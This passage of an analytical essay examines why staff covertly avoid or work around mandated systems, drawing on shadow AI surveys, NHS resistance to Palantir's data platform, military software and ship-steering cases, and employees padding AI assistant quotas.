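Research on shadow IT began long before chatbots. *Shadow Systems* (Behrens, 2009) describes an Australian university where a faculty relied on its own web system because the central software did not meet its needs. Behrens saw such systems as a source of useful ideas as well as of cost and conflict. Haag and Eckhardt's short overview, *Shadow IT* (2017), also points to gaps between the approved software and the work, and to how easily staff can now get their own software online. Shadow IT may help staff work faster and show the employer what its own systems lack. The risks include leaked data, breaches of the law and dependence on software that only one or two people understand, as happened with the private program that made Copilot appear to handle a staff fund's data.

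On this account, people usually turn to shadow IT because the approved software lacks something they need, which is a weaker warning than a wrong answer would be. Sometimes there is no approved software at all. A 2025 MIT study described by Lichtenberg found that staff at more than 90% of companies used their own chatbot accounts for everyday work, often without approval. Only 40% of the companies had an official subscription, so at least half had staff using personal accounts and no official subscription for them to reject. Shadow AI in those companies showed that people wanted a chatbot, but it could not show that an approved one was bad.

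Using a substitute is equally uninformative if the worker doesn't know what the approved tool is, which was true of 34% of workers in WalkMe's survey. Lichtenberg adds that 88% of the executives surveyed believed employees had adequate tools, while only 21% of workers agreed. WalkMe has an interest in such findings, but with a gap that wide, much shadow AI is more likely due to unmet need than defiance. Although 78% of the executives wanted to discipline workers for using shadow AI, 62% conceded that people overstate its risk compared with the risk of not using AI at all.

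Employers have good reason to stop some shadow IT. Some of the employees Writer surveyed had put company information into unapproved tools. A hospital could not allow that with patients' records, however good the tool was, but it could still ask what the approved tool had failed to do.

### A data platform for England's hospitals

England's NHS Federated Data Platform is harder to interpret, because people who dislike what it does often also dislike who made it. It is mainly software for connecting and displaying data, so it is better evidence about required systems in general than about AI. Most of the substitutes are local systems that hospitals have approved, so they are not shadow IT.

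Hospitals often keep information about patients, staff and operating theatres in separate systems. The NHS Federated Data Platform sits above those systems and shows their data together, for example to help staff schedule an operation (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs). Each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or other health services, has its own copy, called an instance. In November 2023, NHS England, which runs the programme, awarded a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to a consortium led by Palantir.

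Officials disagree about whether there is a mandate. In July 2024, NHS England wrote to all trusts saying they must begin using the Federated Data Platform (FDP) within two years, according to Digital Health's *More than half of acute trusts signed up to the NHS FDP* (2024). Under later planning guidance, every trust was expected to join and begin using the core products by 2028/29. Yet in *NHS England* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, junior minister Ahmed maintained that the platform "has not been formally mandated". Six months later, Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2026) said in response to an information request that use of the platform "has been mandated to all NHS organisations".

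The 2024 letter states no penalty, but it is still a mandate in the sense used here. It applies to organisations, and reaches an individual analyst only when a manager assigns work on the platform. The BMJ's *Palantir* (2026) reports that a coalition of unions and health and human rights groups emailed trusts to urge them not to sign up. A trust could follow this advice openly, but an analyst in a trust that has signed up may have to avoid the platform quietly.

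### Signed up, live and in use

Counts of participating trusts depend on the date and on how participation is defined. A trust has signed up once it signs a memorandum of understanding. It is live once it has an instance that its staff could use. It has adopted a product, such as the one for planning discharges, once it makes that product part of its normal work. The product is in use only when staff do the work with it.

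Signing up commits an NHS trust to little. Farr (2025), writing for the NHS's local data chiefs, said in *Letter from Chief Data and Analytical Officers' Network (CDAON) to NHS England* that many had signed up but that this "does not equate to full endorsement". According to Corporate Watch, a research group that opposes the rollout, NHS England assured one trust that signing did not commit it to any timeframe.

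Corporate Watch also used a freedom of information request to find out how many of the signed-up trusts were using the platform in early 2025. A year later, in another parliamentary answer, *NHS Trusts*, Merron (2026) gave the number of trusts that were "live or in delivery", which includes some still preparing to start. The table compares these figures with those in the Financial Times' *NHS staff boycott Palantir's data platform over ethical concerns* and NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026). About 205 trusts in England could join.

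| Date | Signed up | Live or using | Reporting benefits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 96 | 34 actively using | Not given | Corporate Watch |
| End of January 2026 | 167 | 110 live or in delivery | Not given | Merron |
| End of February 2026 | 168 | 123 using | 80 | Financial Times |
| End of May 2026 | 170 | 139 live | 137 | NHS England |

Between February and May 2026, the number of trusts reporting benefits rose by 57, but only 16 more were live or using the platform. A broader definition of benefit may explain part of the rise, because the May figure includes analysts' back-office tools as well as tools for patient care. Far fewer trusts benefit from any single product. At the end of March, NHS England counted 39 benefiting from the operating-theatre module, 27 from a tool that checks waiting-time records, 25 from the discharge tool and 16 from the outpatient tool.

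None of these figures measure how many people use a product or how often. If half of a trust's analysts quietly kept using their old dashboards, the trust would still count as live.

### Objections to the software and to the supplier

The best-known complaint about the software came from Leeds Teaching Hospitals, which wrote in late 2024 that "we would lose functionality rather than gain it" by adopting the platform's products. Leeds had read descriptions of the products but had not used them. It later told Democracy for Sale (*Palantir's NHS data platform rejected by most hospitals*) that it would keep its own systems for outpatient care and discharge planning but was working to introduce the platform's tools for treatment referrals. By June 2026, NHS England's *NHS organisations live with NHS Federated Data Platform* listed Leeds.

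Trusts in Wigan and East Kent were also on the list, though Corporate Watch had named them among those that thought the platform a backward step. They may have changed their minds, found some products better than others, or given in to pressure. Greater Manchester's health board, which plans services for the area, was not on the list. Its chief analyst had warned that adoption could be "time-consuming and possibly retrograde" and had mentioned public unease about Palantir.

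Farr's letter treats the two objections separately. The data chiefs fully supported connecting the NHS's data, but many already had tools that did more than the platform's, and they worried about the cost of switching and about their analysts losing skills. They left NHS England to defend the choice of supplier, while noting that public trust is "hard won and easily lost". Two months later, according to Corporate Watch, they wrote again to warn of "patient safety risks" if old systems closed before the platform could replace them. This is the most direct safety warning in the case, and it concerns the timing of the switch rather than a fault in the platform.

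Individual staff seldom separate their reasons so clearly. A senior official who manages data analysts told the Financial Times that a "significant number" openly refuse to work on the platform and ask for other tasks, while a "silent majority" feel uncomfortable. Another official, who called Palantir "ethically bankrupt", knew of colleagues who work as slowly as they can when pressed to use its software. Working slowly is close to covert non-use, but this account is second-hand, from someone who shares the objection, and nobody has counted how many people do it.

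A third official said that their team's method "is to just not use it". The reasons were partly ethical and partly that they had better ways to do the work, and the official felt sick at every login. Removing just one of these objections might not change this person's behaviour, so there may be no single real reason.

In other accounts, the main objection is to the software. One digital worker told Corporate Watch that Power BI and Tableau, two widely used programs for analysing data, were "quicker, easier, and far more intuitive". That worker plainly doesn't object to data software in general. But Corporate Watch gathered its accounts with a group campaigning against Palantir, so the people quoted are unlikely to be typical. In openDemocracy's *We're NHS analysts organising together against Palantir. Here's why*, the organisers of an open letter describe risks to data quality and patient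 trust as well as the loss of national sovereignty, and someone could sign because of any one of these concerns.

### Whether the platform helps

If the platform clearly improved care, staff who avoid it would have a weaker case against how it works. NHS England's best evidence concerns OPTICA, the discharge tool, which gathers the information staff need to send patients home once they are well enough. Comparing the 12 months before and after trusts introduced OPTICA, NHS England found that average delay days (days spent in hospital after a patient is well enough to leave) fell by 13.58% for patients who had been in hospital for more than a week. It also credits the platform's inpatient tool with 111,589 additional patients having procedures in operating theatres.

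Comparisons of this kind cannot show what caused a change, because a hospital may have hired more staff or opened more beds in the same year. NHS England added a warning about this to its methods page in June 2026 and agreed in July to add one to the main page, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*. *NHS trusts operating on fewer patients with Palantir FDP, warns Foxglove* (Adshead, 2026) reports a figure that opponents like to quote, that about 30% of hospitals using the scheduling tools carry out fewer procedures than before, but this doesn't show that the tools caused the drop either.

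The Health Foundation (2026), an independent charity, made a better comparison by including trusts without OPTICA. It found no meaningful difference in delays between trusts with and without it. Trusts with OPTICA had been improving gradually before they introduced it and continued at about the same rate. An NHS England case study had reported a 37% fall in delay days at South Tyneside and Sunderland for patients staying more than three weeks, but the charity found that performance there had become markedly worse. It added that OPTICA might still help staff in other ways.

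NHS England disputes this in an unpublished report, which Koopman (2026) describes in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'*. NHS England argues that the Health Foundation included many short stays, which OPTICA is not mainly meant to shorten. Among long-stay patients, delay days fell by 14.1–14.9% at trusts with OPTICA and rose by 2.9–3.5% at the others. This difference of 17 or 18 percentage points is large, but OPTICA may not have caused it. Trusts did not adopt the tool at random, and those that adopted it early may have been working harder on discharges anyway.

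NHS England also calculated a 28% reduction for patients whom staff managed directly through OPTICA. This could be the tool's true effect when people use it, or staff may have used it mostly for patients who were easier to send home. The sales workers at the Chinese education company, by contrast, gave their algorithm the least promising customers, which made it look worse than it was.

Covert non-use makes such results even harder to interpret. Suppose OPTICA prevents a fifth of delay days when staff use it, but staff at one trust use it for only a quarter of their patients. If all patients have similar delays, the trust's total falls by just 5%, which normal variation could hide. An evaluator who assumed everyone was using the tool would conclude that it hardly worked, and staff who had avoided it could cite that conclusion as a reason to keep avoiding it.

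NHS England's commissioned evaluation by Imperial College London therefore needs to record how much staff actually use each product. It will prioritise OPTICA and the inpatient tool. The final report is due in 2029, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026).

### How much the avoidance says about safety

Someone who objects to Palantir on principle will avoid its software whether or not it has a fault, so their avoidance is very weak evidence that the software is unsafe. Most of the staff quoted in the Financial Times object on principle. Their objections may be good reasons for the NHS to choose another supplier, but they are not evidence that patients are in danger.

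Comparing products is more informative, because Palantir is involved in all of them. If people objected only to the company, they would avoid every product about equally. Leeds planned to take the referral tools but keep its own systems for outpatients and discharges, so the products themselves probably influenced its choices. Differences in national uptake between products are weaker evidence, since some products are newer than others and an ambulance trust has no use for an operating-theatre schedule.

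A complaint about functionality can be well founded without concerning safety. A clumsy dashboard wastes an analyst's time, whereas a mistake on a waiting list could mean that a patient misses an operation. The inpatient and outpatient tools flag entries that may no longer belong on the list, such as duplicates, and staff then decide whether to remove them. By the end of March 2026, staff had requested more than 300,000 removals this way. NHS England describes these removals as safe but does not report an error rate with its totals.

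Critics have complained of inaccurate data, which could cause patients to be wrongly removed, though the staff quoted by the Financial Times and Corporate Watch do not describe a case. A trust could check for wrongful removals by reviewing a random sample of removed patients, whatever anyone thinks of Palantir. Leicestershire Partnership knew of no clinical concerns about the move, but that is no reassurance, because the trust had not begun to use the platform.

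The government has decided to change the contract without deciding whether the software's critics were right. On 16 November 2026, James Frith, the health minister, told MPs that Palantir's contract would run until 2029 and then end, and that the search for a new contract would begin in the second half of 2027. He cited "over-dependence" on a single technology. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) had made a similar argument in June. In October, the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on health data, had asked ministers to give weight to public and professional trust (*NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). All of these concerns could apply even to a platform that worked perfectly.

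Palantir may stay, since Frith did not say whether it could bid again. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) dismisses the promise of a new supplier as only words so far. If another company wins, the NHS will have something like a substitution test. Staff who avoid the current platform but take up similar tools from the new supplier were probably objecting to Palantir, while those who keep using their local systems probably had other reasons. The test would be imperfect because the new software might also differ in quality.

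Trusts could test the software without waiting until 2029. They could ask analysts with no strong feelings about Palantir to do the same tasks on the platform and on the local system, and compare the time taken and the mistakes made.

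## Military cases: whether bypassing a system creates its own danger

American soldiers in Afghanistan who asked for Palantir's software had a more urgent complaint than the NHS's analysts. They thought the Army's own system was too slow to help them find buried bombs. F-35 squadrons have flown aircraft that their maintenance software had flagged for grounding. The captain of the destroyer John S. McCain often had his crew steer in a backup mode, and the ship was in that mode when it hit a tanker in August 2017, killing ten sailors.

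The three systems were software for analysing intelligence, software for tracking aircraft maintenance, and an automated ship's bridge. None was AI in the modern sense, and the people who bypassed them were mostly open about it, at least within their own units. But official investigators examined all three systems, so readers can consider separately whether people had a sound reason to bypass a system and whether they did so safely.

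### Soldiers who wanted different software

The Army built the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) to bring together intelligence such as intercepted messages, satellite images and informants' reports. It helped analysts with fusion, which means combining information from different sources about the same person, unit or event. In Afghanistan, such information had been in separate databases that often could not exchange it.

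The Army issued DCGS-A, and a unit that wanted another system needed permission. In November 2011, the 82nd Airborne Division asked to buy Palantir's software for $2.5 million. In a memo obtained by The Washington Times (2012), the division said that hard analytical problems took several days with the existing tools and a few hours with Palantir. The New Republic reports that the Army refused and sent more of its own system. The Army agreed that another task force needed to share information securely and in real time, but returned its request for Palantir "without action", according to The Washington Times.

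Most units that rejected DCGS-A did so openly. By December 2012, combat units had made at least 13 requests for an alternative, and the Army said it had granted nine. An aide to Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman who supported Palantir, objected that some commanders had waited months for approval and others had bypassed the Army and obtained Palantir's software from other agencies.

The nearest thing to covert non-use came later, among special operations troops. *Is bureaucratic red tape hindering how special ops can do its job?* (Dilanian, 2015) quotes an email from an intelligence officer in the 5th Special Forces Group. The officer wrote that the unit had taken DCGS only because it came with much-needed laptops, and that "we do not plan to use any of the DCGS apps or tools". An equipment count would have recorded this unit as a user. The person who passed on the email asked Dilanian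 not to identify the officer, who might have faced retaliation. *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle* (Brill, 2017) reports that DCGS-A often sat unplugged under desks at outposts, but gives no figures.

Army leaders explained the requests as a matter of taste. "People have preferences," Major General Stephen Fogarty, the head of Army intelligence and security, told reporters in December 2012. He said ease of use had been very important to the units that chose Palantir. Another general said, "We are not fighting Palantir," according to Inside Defense. RAND's *Calling for a Time-Out in the Army Intelligence Software Debate* (2013) compared the choice to one between Macs and PCs. It also warned against comparing the two products directly, because Palantir competed with only some of the many tools in DCGS-A.

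Preference was probably part of the objection to DCGS-A. One colonel who had been a division's intelligence officer in eastern Afghanistan said the system had met his requirements. But ease of use affects safety if it determines how soon a patrol learns about a bomb, and the Army could have checked the 82nd Airborne's claim about time.

### What the Army's tests found

The Pentagon's chief weapons tester (DOT&E) tested DCGS-A but did not compare it with Palantir. In a 2011 laboratory test, the newest version had an essential failure every 3.8 hours on average, against a requirement of 160 hours. DOT&E still judged it mature enough to go into production for a field test. A brigade then used it at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in May and June 2012. DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2012) concluded that it was not operationally effective, not suitable and not able to survive a cyberattack.

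Much of the trouble came from the layout. The fusion tools were in a top-secret area, but most of the data analysts needed to combine were classified only as secret and kept outside it. A single secured door connected the two areas in the laboratory, but wire barriers and guarded entrances separated them in the field, so analysts lost time walking back and forth and passing data through a security gateway. Server restarts and other failures also interrupted key tasks every eight hours on average, and people often had to redo lost work. The laboratory test had missed the layout problem, which suggests one reason to take field complaints seriously even when a system has passed earlier checks.

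The failed test does not fully vindicate the soldiers in Afghanistan, however, because they were complaining about older versions without the new top-secret section. The Army removed that section, and DOT&E then judged the system at least as good as the one already in the field, which was a low standard if the soldiers were right about that one.

In April 2012, the Army Test and Evaluation Command finished another report, this one on Palantir itself, based on interviews with soldiers in Afghanistan. It praised Palantir and recommended installing more of it. The Washington Times reports that the Army then withdrew the report, ordered every copy destroyed and issued a less favourable version dated May. An Army official wrote in an internal email that the original contained inaccuracies.

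An Army general investigated and found no improper influence, but Hunter rejected that conclusion. According to the Washington Times, the general's own report says that an official in the Army's intelligence directorate, which backed DCGS-A, complained on 12 May about the recommendation to provide Palantir servers. The next day, an officer at the test command said he was rescinding the report containing that recommendation. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly, because the complaint may have pointed out a real mistake.

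The revision did make one sound warning harder to find. In its recommendations, the April report had quoted a supervisor who called DCGS "overcomplicated" and said that the skills needed to use it were easily lost without constant practice. The May version moved this comment to the back pages, among many others. Nearly four years later, DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2016) also described the system as complex and the skills it demanded as perishable.

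By then DCGS-A had improved. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2016) describes a two-week field test in 2015. Testers hid clues about bomb factories and troop movements in a huge database of other intelligence. The brigade found the relevant information quickly and drew accurate conclusions, and its commander said that useful products took hours instead of days or weeks. DOT&E now rated the system effective, and suitable if the Army trained its users intensively. Heavy users still had to restart it about every 20 hours. The brigade had also had three training events before the test, which an ordinary unit might not get.

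### Who stood to gain

Both sides of this dispute had money at stake. According to Strategic Study India's *How Silicon Valley's Palantir wired Washington* (2016), Hunter became Palantir's biggest supporter in Congress after a lobbyist and close family friend introduced him to the company. Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and other firms behind DCGS also had lobbyists and long relationships with Pentagon buyers. Of six special operations requests for Palantir that Dilanian examined, the Army had approved only two, both after members of Congress intervened. Political backing evidently helped a unit get the software, regardless of its needs.

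These interests are more reason to doubt the praise for Palantir than the criticism of DCGS-A. DOT&E had no product to sell, and its findings don't depend on trusting Hunter or Palantir. The evidence that Palantir was better comes mainly from the units that wanted it. They had no obvious financial motive and were risking their lives, but they didn't run a controlled comparison.

Palantir sued in 2016 after the Army's requirements kept it from bidding for the next version, and a judge ordered the Army to reconsider. In 2018, the Army tested battalion-level replacements from Palantir and Raytheon. DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2019) reports that soldiers found the new software useful and user-friendly, although DOT&E thought the first phase produced too little data to compare the two properly. The Army chose Palantir for work that could be worth more than $800 million, according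 to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. The award shows that the Army came to accept a commercial product, but it doesn't show which software was better in 2011.

Bypassing DCGS-A could also keep intelligence from other units, and a unit satisfied with its new software might not notice. Fogarty said that once a brigade switched to Palantir, its data were no longer fully available to other intelligence systems. He had a programme to defend, but the RAND researchers also noted that Palantir did not connect to every military database. Suppose one brigade records a bomb-maker's name in Palantir and the brigade next door searches for it in DCGS-A. The search may find nothing, which could endanger soldiers who did not choose the software. The loss may have been smaller in practice, since a Marine intelligence officer told Brill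 that what he entered in DCGS-A usually stayed on his own laptop because he had no secure connection. The Army could have reduced the danger by connecting the two systems, without deciding which was better.

### Grounding orders from faulty records

The F-35 fighter depends on software called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to schedule maintenance, order parts, plan missions and track training. ALIS keeps an electronic record of the aircraft's parts. When a record is missing or wrong, ALIS may signal that the aircraft should not fly, even if the part has no defect.

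The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, visited five F-35 sites for *F-35 Sustainment* (2020). Users at all five said that records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, and that ALIS therefore signaled that aircraft should be grounded when maintenance crews knew they were safe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, users at one site encountered between zero and 400 record problems a week during six months of 2019. Not all of these problems would have grounded an aircraft.

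Squadrons relied on ALIS for their daily work, but their leaders made the final decision to fly and sometimes went against its signal. These decisions are closer to overrides than to covert non-use, since the leaders knew about the warning and told government auditors what they had done. One commander said that in wartime his squadron would accept the risk and fly. GAO noted the risk in such decisions, describing the leaders as "assuming operational risk to meet mission requirements".

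The risk depends on what a squadron does before it ignores a signal from ALIS. A mechanic who inspects the part has better evidence than a corrupt record provides. But suppose 200 false signals arrive for every real one, and alert fatigue leads a busy crew to stop inspecting. Ignoring the signal would be right 200 times out of 201, and the other time an aircraft would take off with a faulty part. The crew would have as much reason as before to distrust ALIS, but it would no longer be doing the inspections that made ignoring the signals safe.

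GAO was more troubled that the Department of Defense could not tell how much ALIS was keeping aircraft on the ground. GAO had recommended in 2014 that the department measure how well ALIS performed, but six years later the department still had no process for doing so. Users agreed that ALIS did some harm to readiness, but nobody could measure it. When a squadron flies aircraft that ALIS would keep on the ground, the harm is even harder to see, because those aircraft count as available.

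The department planned to replace ALIS with a new system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which could have been in full operation by December 2022. GAO's follow-up notes to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) instead describe a more gradual programme of upgrades to ALIS under the name ODIN. In April 2026, the department showed GAO that it had set targets for ODIN, such as how quickly people can complete certain maintenance tasks, and was tracking its effect on the fleet. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented, twelve years after it first asked for such measurements. The notes do not give the results, so they do not show whether false groundings have become rarer.

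### A captain who preferred the backup mode

The steering system on the John S. McCain caused the most serious harm of the three. Technicians installed the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System on the ship in 2016. It combined radar with digital charts and let sailors control the rudder and propellers through touch screens. The Navy wanted it partly because it would allow as few as three sailors to keep watch on the bridge.

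Written guidance made "computer-assisted manual" the normal steering mode, but the McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often ordered "backup manual", which gave the crew more direct control. He did this openly. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) reports that this workaround was common on the McCain and similar ships.

Accounts differ on why he preferred it. Miller, Rose and colleagues, writing for the news organisation ProPublica, describe a captain who had lost faith in the technology. By March 2017, the ship's engineers were calling the system "unstable". The article reports more than 60 "major steering faults" in August alone, but elsewhere it gives a total of 63 alerts, most of them about steering, so there may have been somewhat fewer steering faults. Most were false alarms that the crew fixed quickly, often by restarting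 the system. Another false alarm came at about 4:35 on the morning of the collision, and Sanchez ordered the backup mode within the next minute.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, was more cautious. Sanchez did not tell its investigators that the alarms had influenced him. He said that the backup mode gave a more direct connection to the steering, and that "we were more comfortable in that configuration". He had discussed the system with two other captains, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. Given the timing that morning, the alarms probably influenced his choice, but he might have chosen the backup mode without them.

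### The safeguard that disappeared

In the normal mode, steering moves from one console to another only after sailors at both consoles press a button. In the backup mode, one console can take control alone. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere on the ship could steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. It also meant that a single mistaken touch could transfer steering to another console without anyone noticing, even on an ordinary night in the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

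At about 5:19, Sanchez saw that the young sailor at the helm was struggling with both steering and speed. He ordered a second sailor to take over the speed from the next console. During the change, somebody accidentally transferred the steering as well. The first sailor turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. Both consoles displayed the name of the station in control, but in small green text that neither sailor noticed.

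The transfer had also unlinked the two propellers. When an officer ordered the ship to slow, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller, and the ship began to swing left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, this sailor was on loan from a cruiser with very different controls.

A large red button at the helm could have brought the steering back. Many of the crew wrongly believed that it sent control to the station at the stern, and in the confusion control passed back and forth between the helm and the stern. The ships collided a little over three minutes after the first report of trouble. The collision killed ten sailors and injured another 48.

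NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as "a lack of effective operational oversight of the destroyer by the US Navy". The NTSB found that this had left the crew with too little training and the bridge with inadequate operating procedures. It named three contributing factors:

- The bridge team lost awareness of the situation around the ship.
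- The team did not follow the emergency procedures for a loss of steering, which included warning nearby vessels.
- The ship was in backup manual mode, "which allowed for an unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control".

The workaround was therefore a contributing factor, not the probable cause. In normal mode, one sailor could not have taken the steering by accident. But the propellers could still have come unlinked, and a crew that understood the red button would probably have avoided the collision even in backup mode.

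The NTSB also ruled out the electrical, mechanical and hydraulic parts of the steering and propulsion systems as a factor, and found that the steering never malfunctioned, according to findings reprinted in PassageMaker. It did fault the design of the touch-screen controls, which "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". The captains were right that the system was too complex, but the backup mode was one of the parts they didn't fully understand.

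### How the Navy responded

The Navy at first blamed the collision mainly on the crew. It removed Sanchez from command and charged him with homicide, then dropped that charge when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen also pleaded guilty, although he had himself received no more than an hour of instruction on the system. A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that there was no single cause, and listed complacency, overconfidence and "non-compliance" among the crew's failings.

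The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) covered the McCain collision and three other accidents that year. It observed that sailors who did not fully understand their navigation systems came to place "a false reliance on configurations that were perceived to work more efficiently". This observation refers to all four ships, but it fairly describes the McCain's backup mode. It omits how hard the Navy had made the McCain's system to understand. The manual on board was three years out of date, and the bridge had no written procedure for moving steering from one console to another.

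The Navy had also approved risky workarounds. In 2014, it discovered that one component malfunctioned when tracking more than 150 ships at once. It told sailors to delete ships from the display before the total got that high, and to disconnect a worldwide ship-tracking service if it sent too much data. Both measures kept the system running by giving the crew a less complete picture of the traffic around them.

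An official told Miller and colleagues that, despite these problems, a Navy database for faults in major ship systems held no report mentioning the navigation system until after the collision. An admiral who relied on that database would have thought the system was fine. Frequent use of the backup mode was better evidence of the system's condition, and the Navy could have found it by asking captains which mode they used and why.

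When the Navy finally surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls and most often asked for physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was in charge of ship programmes, conceded that the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex". USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to install the first throttles in the summer of 2020. The Navy later intended to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years and to put the throttles on new ones. The first new ship due to have them, the Ted Stevens, reached the Navy only in December 2025, according to Marine Link's *HII Delivers Destroyer Ted Stevens (DDG 128) to U.S. Navy* (2025).

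Physical throttles should make it easier to see that one propeller is running faster than the other, but they don't by themselves prevent an accidental transfer of steering. To prevent such transfers, NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) recommended that these destroyers use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. It also called for better design, clearer manuals and proof that sailors could transfer the controls. Without those changes, banning the backup mode would have sent crews back to a system they distrusted, with nothing done to make it easier to use.

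### Why a good reason can lead to a dangerous workaround

People have a sound reason to bypass a system when an alternative does the immediate task better. But the system often does other jobs that they may not be thinking about, and a workaround is safe only if those are covered too. The Palantir users replaced their analysis tools but lost some of their ability to share data. The mechanics who inspected a part had a good substitute for its faulty record. The McCain's crew gained more direct steering but lost a safeguard they didn't know they had. Nurses who scan a barcode away from the patient also lose a safeguard, but they usually know which check they are skipping.

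A captain who bypasses a system, like a doctor who ignores prescription software, learns little about the danger from experience when accidents are rare. Suppose a destroyer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision each time it passes through a busy strait in the normal mode, and a 1 in 10,000 chance in the backup mode. After 1,000 passages, there is still about a 90% chance that no ship has collided in the backup mode, compared with 99% in the normal mode. Captains who shared their experiences would see the backup mode's benefits on every voyage and would almost certainly conclude that it was harmless, even though it was ten times as dangerous.

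Judging a workaround requires examining each change separately, along with the conditions in which the crew will use it. Asking whether the person behind it is competent doesn't help much. Sanchez made two changes to the way his crew steered that morning. He used the backup mode, which the NTSB advised against, and he gave control of steering and speed to different sailors, which the Navy later ordered every destroyer captain with this system to do. Even the second change was risky in those conditions, because the crew had hardly practised it and other ships were close.

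The engineers who know what a mode or a shortcut switches off are often best able to help, but they can't if they never hear about the workaround. Concealment would therefore have made these cases worse. The Army could at least argue with the units that asked for Palantir, and auditors could ask squadron leaders why they flew. The Army would have learned nothing from the 5th Special Forces Group's unused software if the email had stayed private. Captains who saw the Navy charge Sanchez with homicide may also have become less willing to mention their own workarounds without protection for reporting them.

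An organisation that discovers a workaround therefore needs to investigate both the workaround and the system it bypasses, since both may be unsafe. Suppose a required system causes ten accidents a year, and the usual workaround causes fifteen. The staff's complaints about the system and the employer's objections to the workaround are both justified. If a simple extra check would cut the workaround's accidents to four, allowing the workaround with that check is the best course until engineers repair the system. On the McCain, it might have been enough for both sailors to say aloud which controls they had before anyone changed the speed.

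## Whether covert non-use can be detected

Asking staff whether they avoid using a mandated AI tool works only if they feel safe enough to answer. Many employers look at usage records instead. These can show that something odd is happening in a large group, but they are poor evidence about any one person, and they become less reliable once staff know that managers are judging them by these records.

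### Why usage counts fail

A count of logins or queries shows that someone opened a tool, but not whether its answers affected the work. It can still be a useful rough guide while nobody has a reason to inflate it. Suppose that, in an office without a quota, people who rely on an AI assistant send it about 60 queries a month and people who avoid it send about 5. A manager could tell the two groups apart from the counts. If the manager then demands 50 queries a month, the people who avoid the assistant will send 50, and the manager will no longer be able to identify them from the counts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

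Token counts vary widely even among people doing similar amounts of work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and compared their token use with their commits (saved sets of code changes). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits.

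An engineer who uses many tokens but produces little code isn't necessarily faking use. In a company survey, technical staff reported also using a coding agent for other work, such as research or planning, in nearly nine out of ten assessments of it. Much of the token count also comes from agents re-sending the earlier conversation at every step, which is why the typical call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

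Low use is hard to interpret too. Another 178 JetBrains engineers had no recorded tokens, but they had made a median of 65 commits in the seven weeks before the study, compared with 52 for engineers with recorded tokens. That difference could be due to chance. Some of the 178 may have been using chatbots that the company's system doesn't count.

Some employers are now abandoning these targets, though mostly because of the expense. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped its leaderboard of AI use and that Meta, Uber and AT&T have capped employees' AI use. *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026) attributes the wider retreat to rising bills without a similar rise in productivity. A cap can make the count too low rather than too high, since someone close to the limit may switch to a personal account.

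Reports of employees inflating their usage are anecdotal, according to Agarwal and colleagues. But researchers could measure this inflation at one Chinese company because they obtained the text of every query.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

In September 2026, Gong and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong published their study of the company, which makes medical devices and employs about 9,000 people. In March 2025, the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production employees an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With the assistant, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. After a month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

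On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. An employee who missed the target once would receive a formal warning, and one who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The company could see in its own records that the other 41% had still sent nothing, so their non-use wasn't covert.

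The people who did use the assistant kept very close to the target. Their monthly totals were exactly 200 in 12% of cases and no higher than 220 in 95%. The assistant's screen showed each employee a running total, which made it easy to stop at the required number.

They also tended to leave their queries until the end of the month. An even spread would have put about 5% of the month's queries on each working day, but each day in the first half of the month had about 3%, and each of the last few days had 7–8%. The deadline was probably responsible for much of this surge, since the surge shrank when the company later lowered the target, though some work does pile up at the end of a month.

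The queries themselves are the most direct evidence of faked use. Under the 200-query target, 31% were either repeats or unrelated to work.

### How the researchers judged the queries

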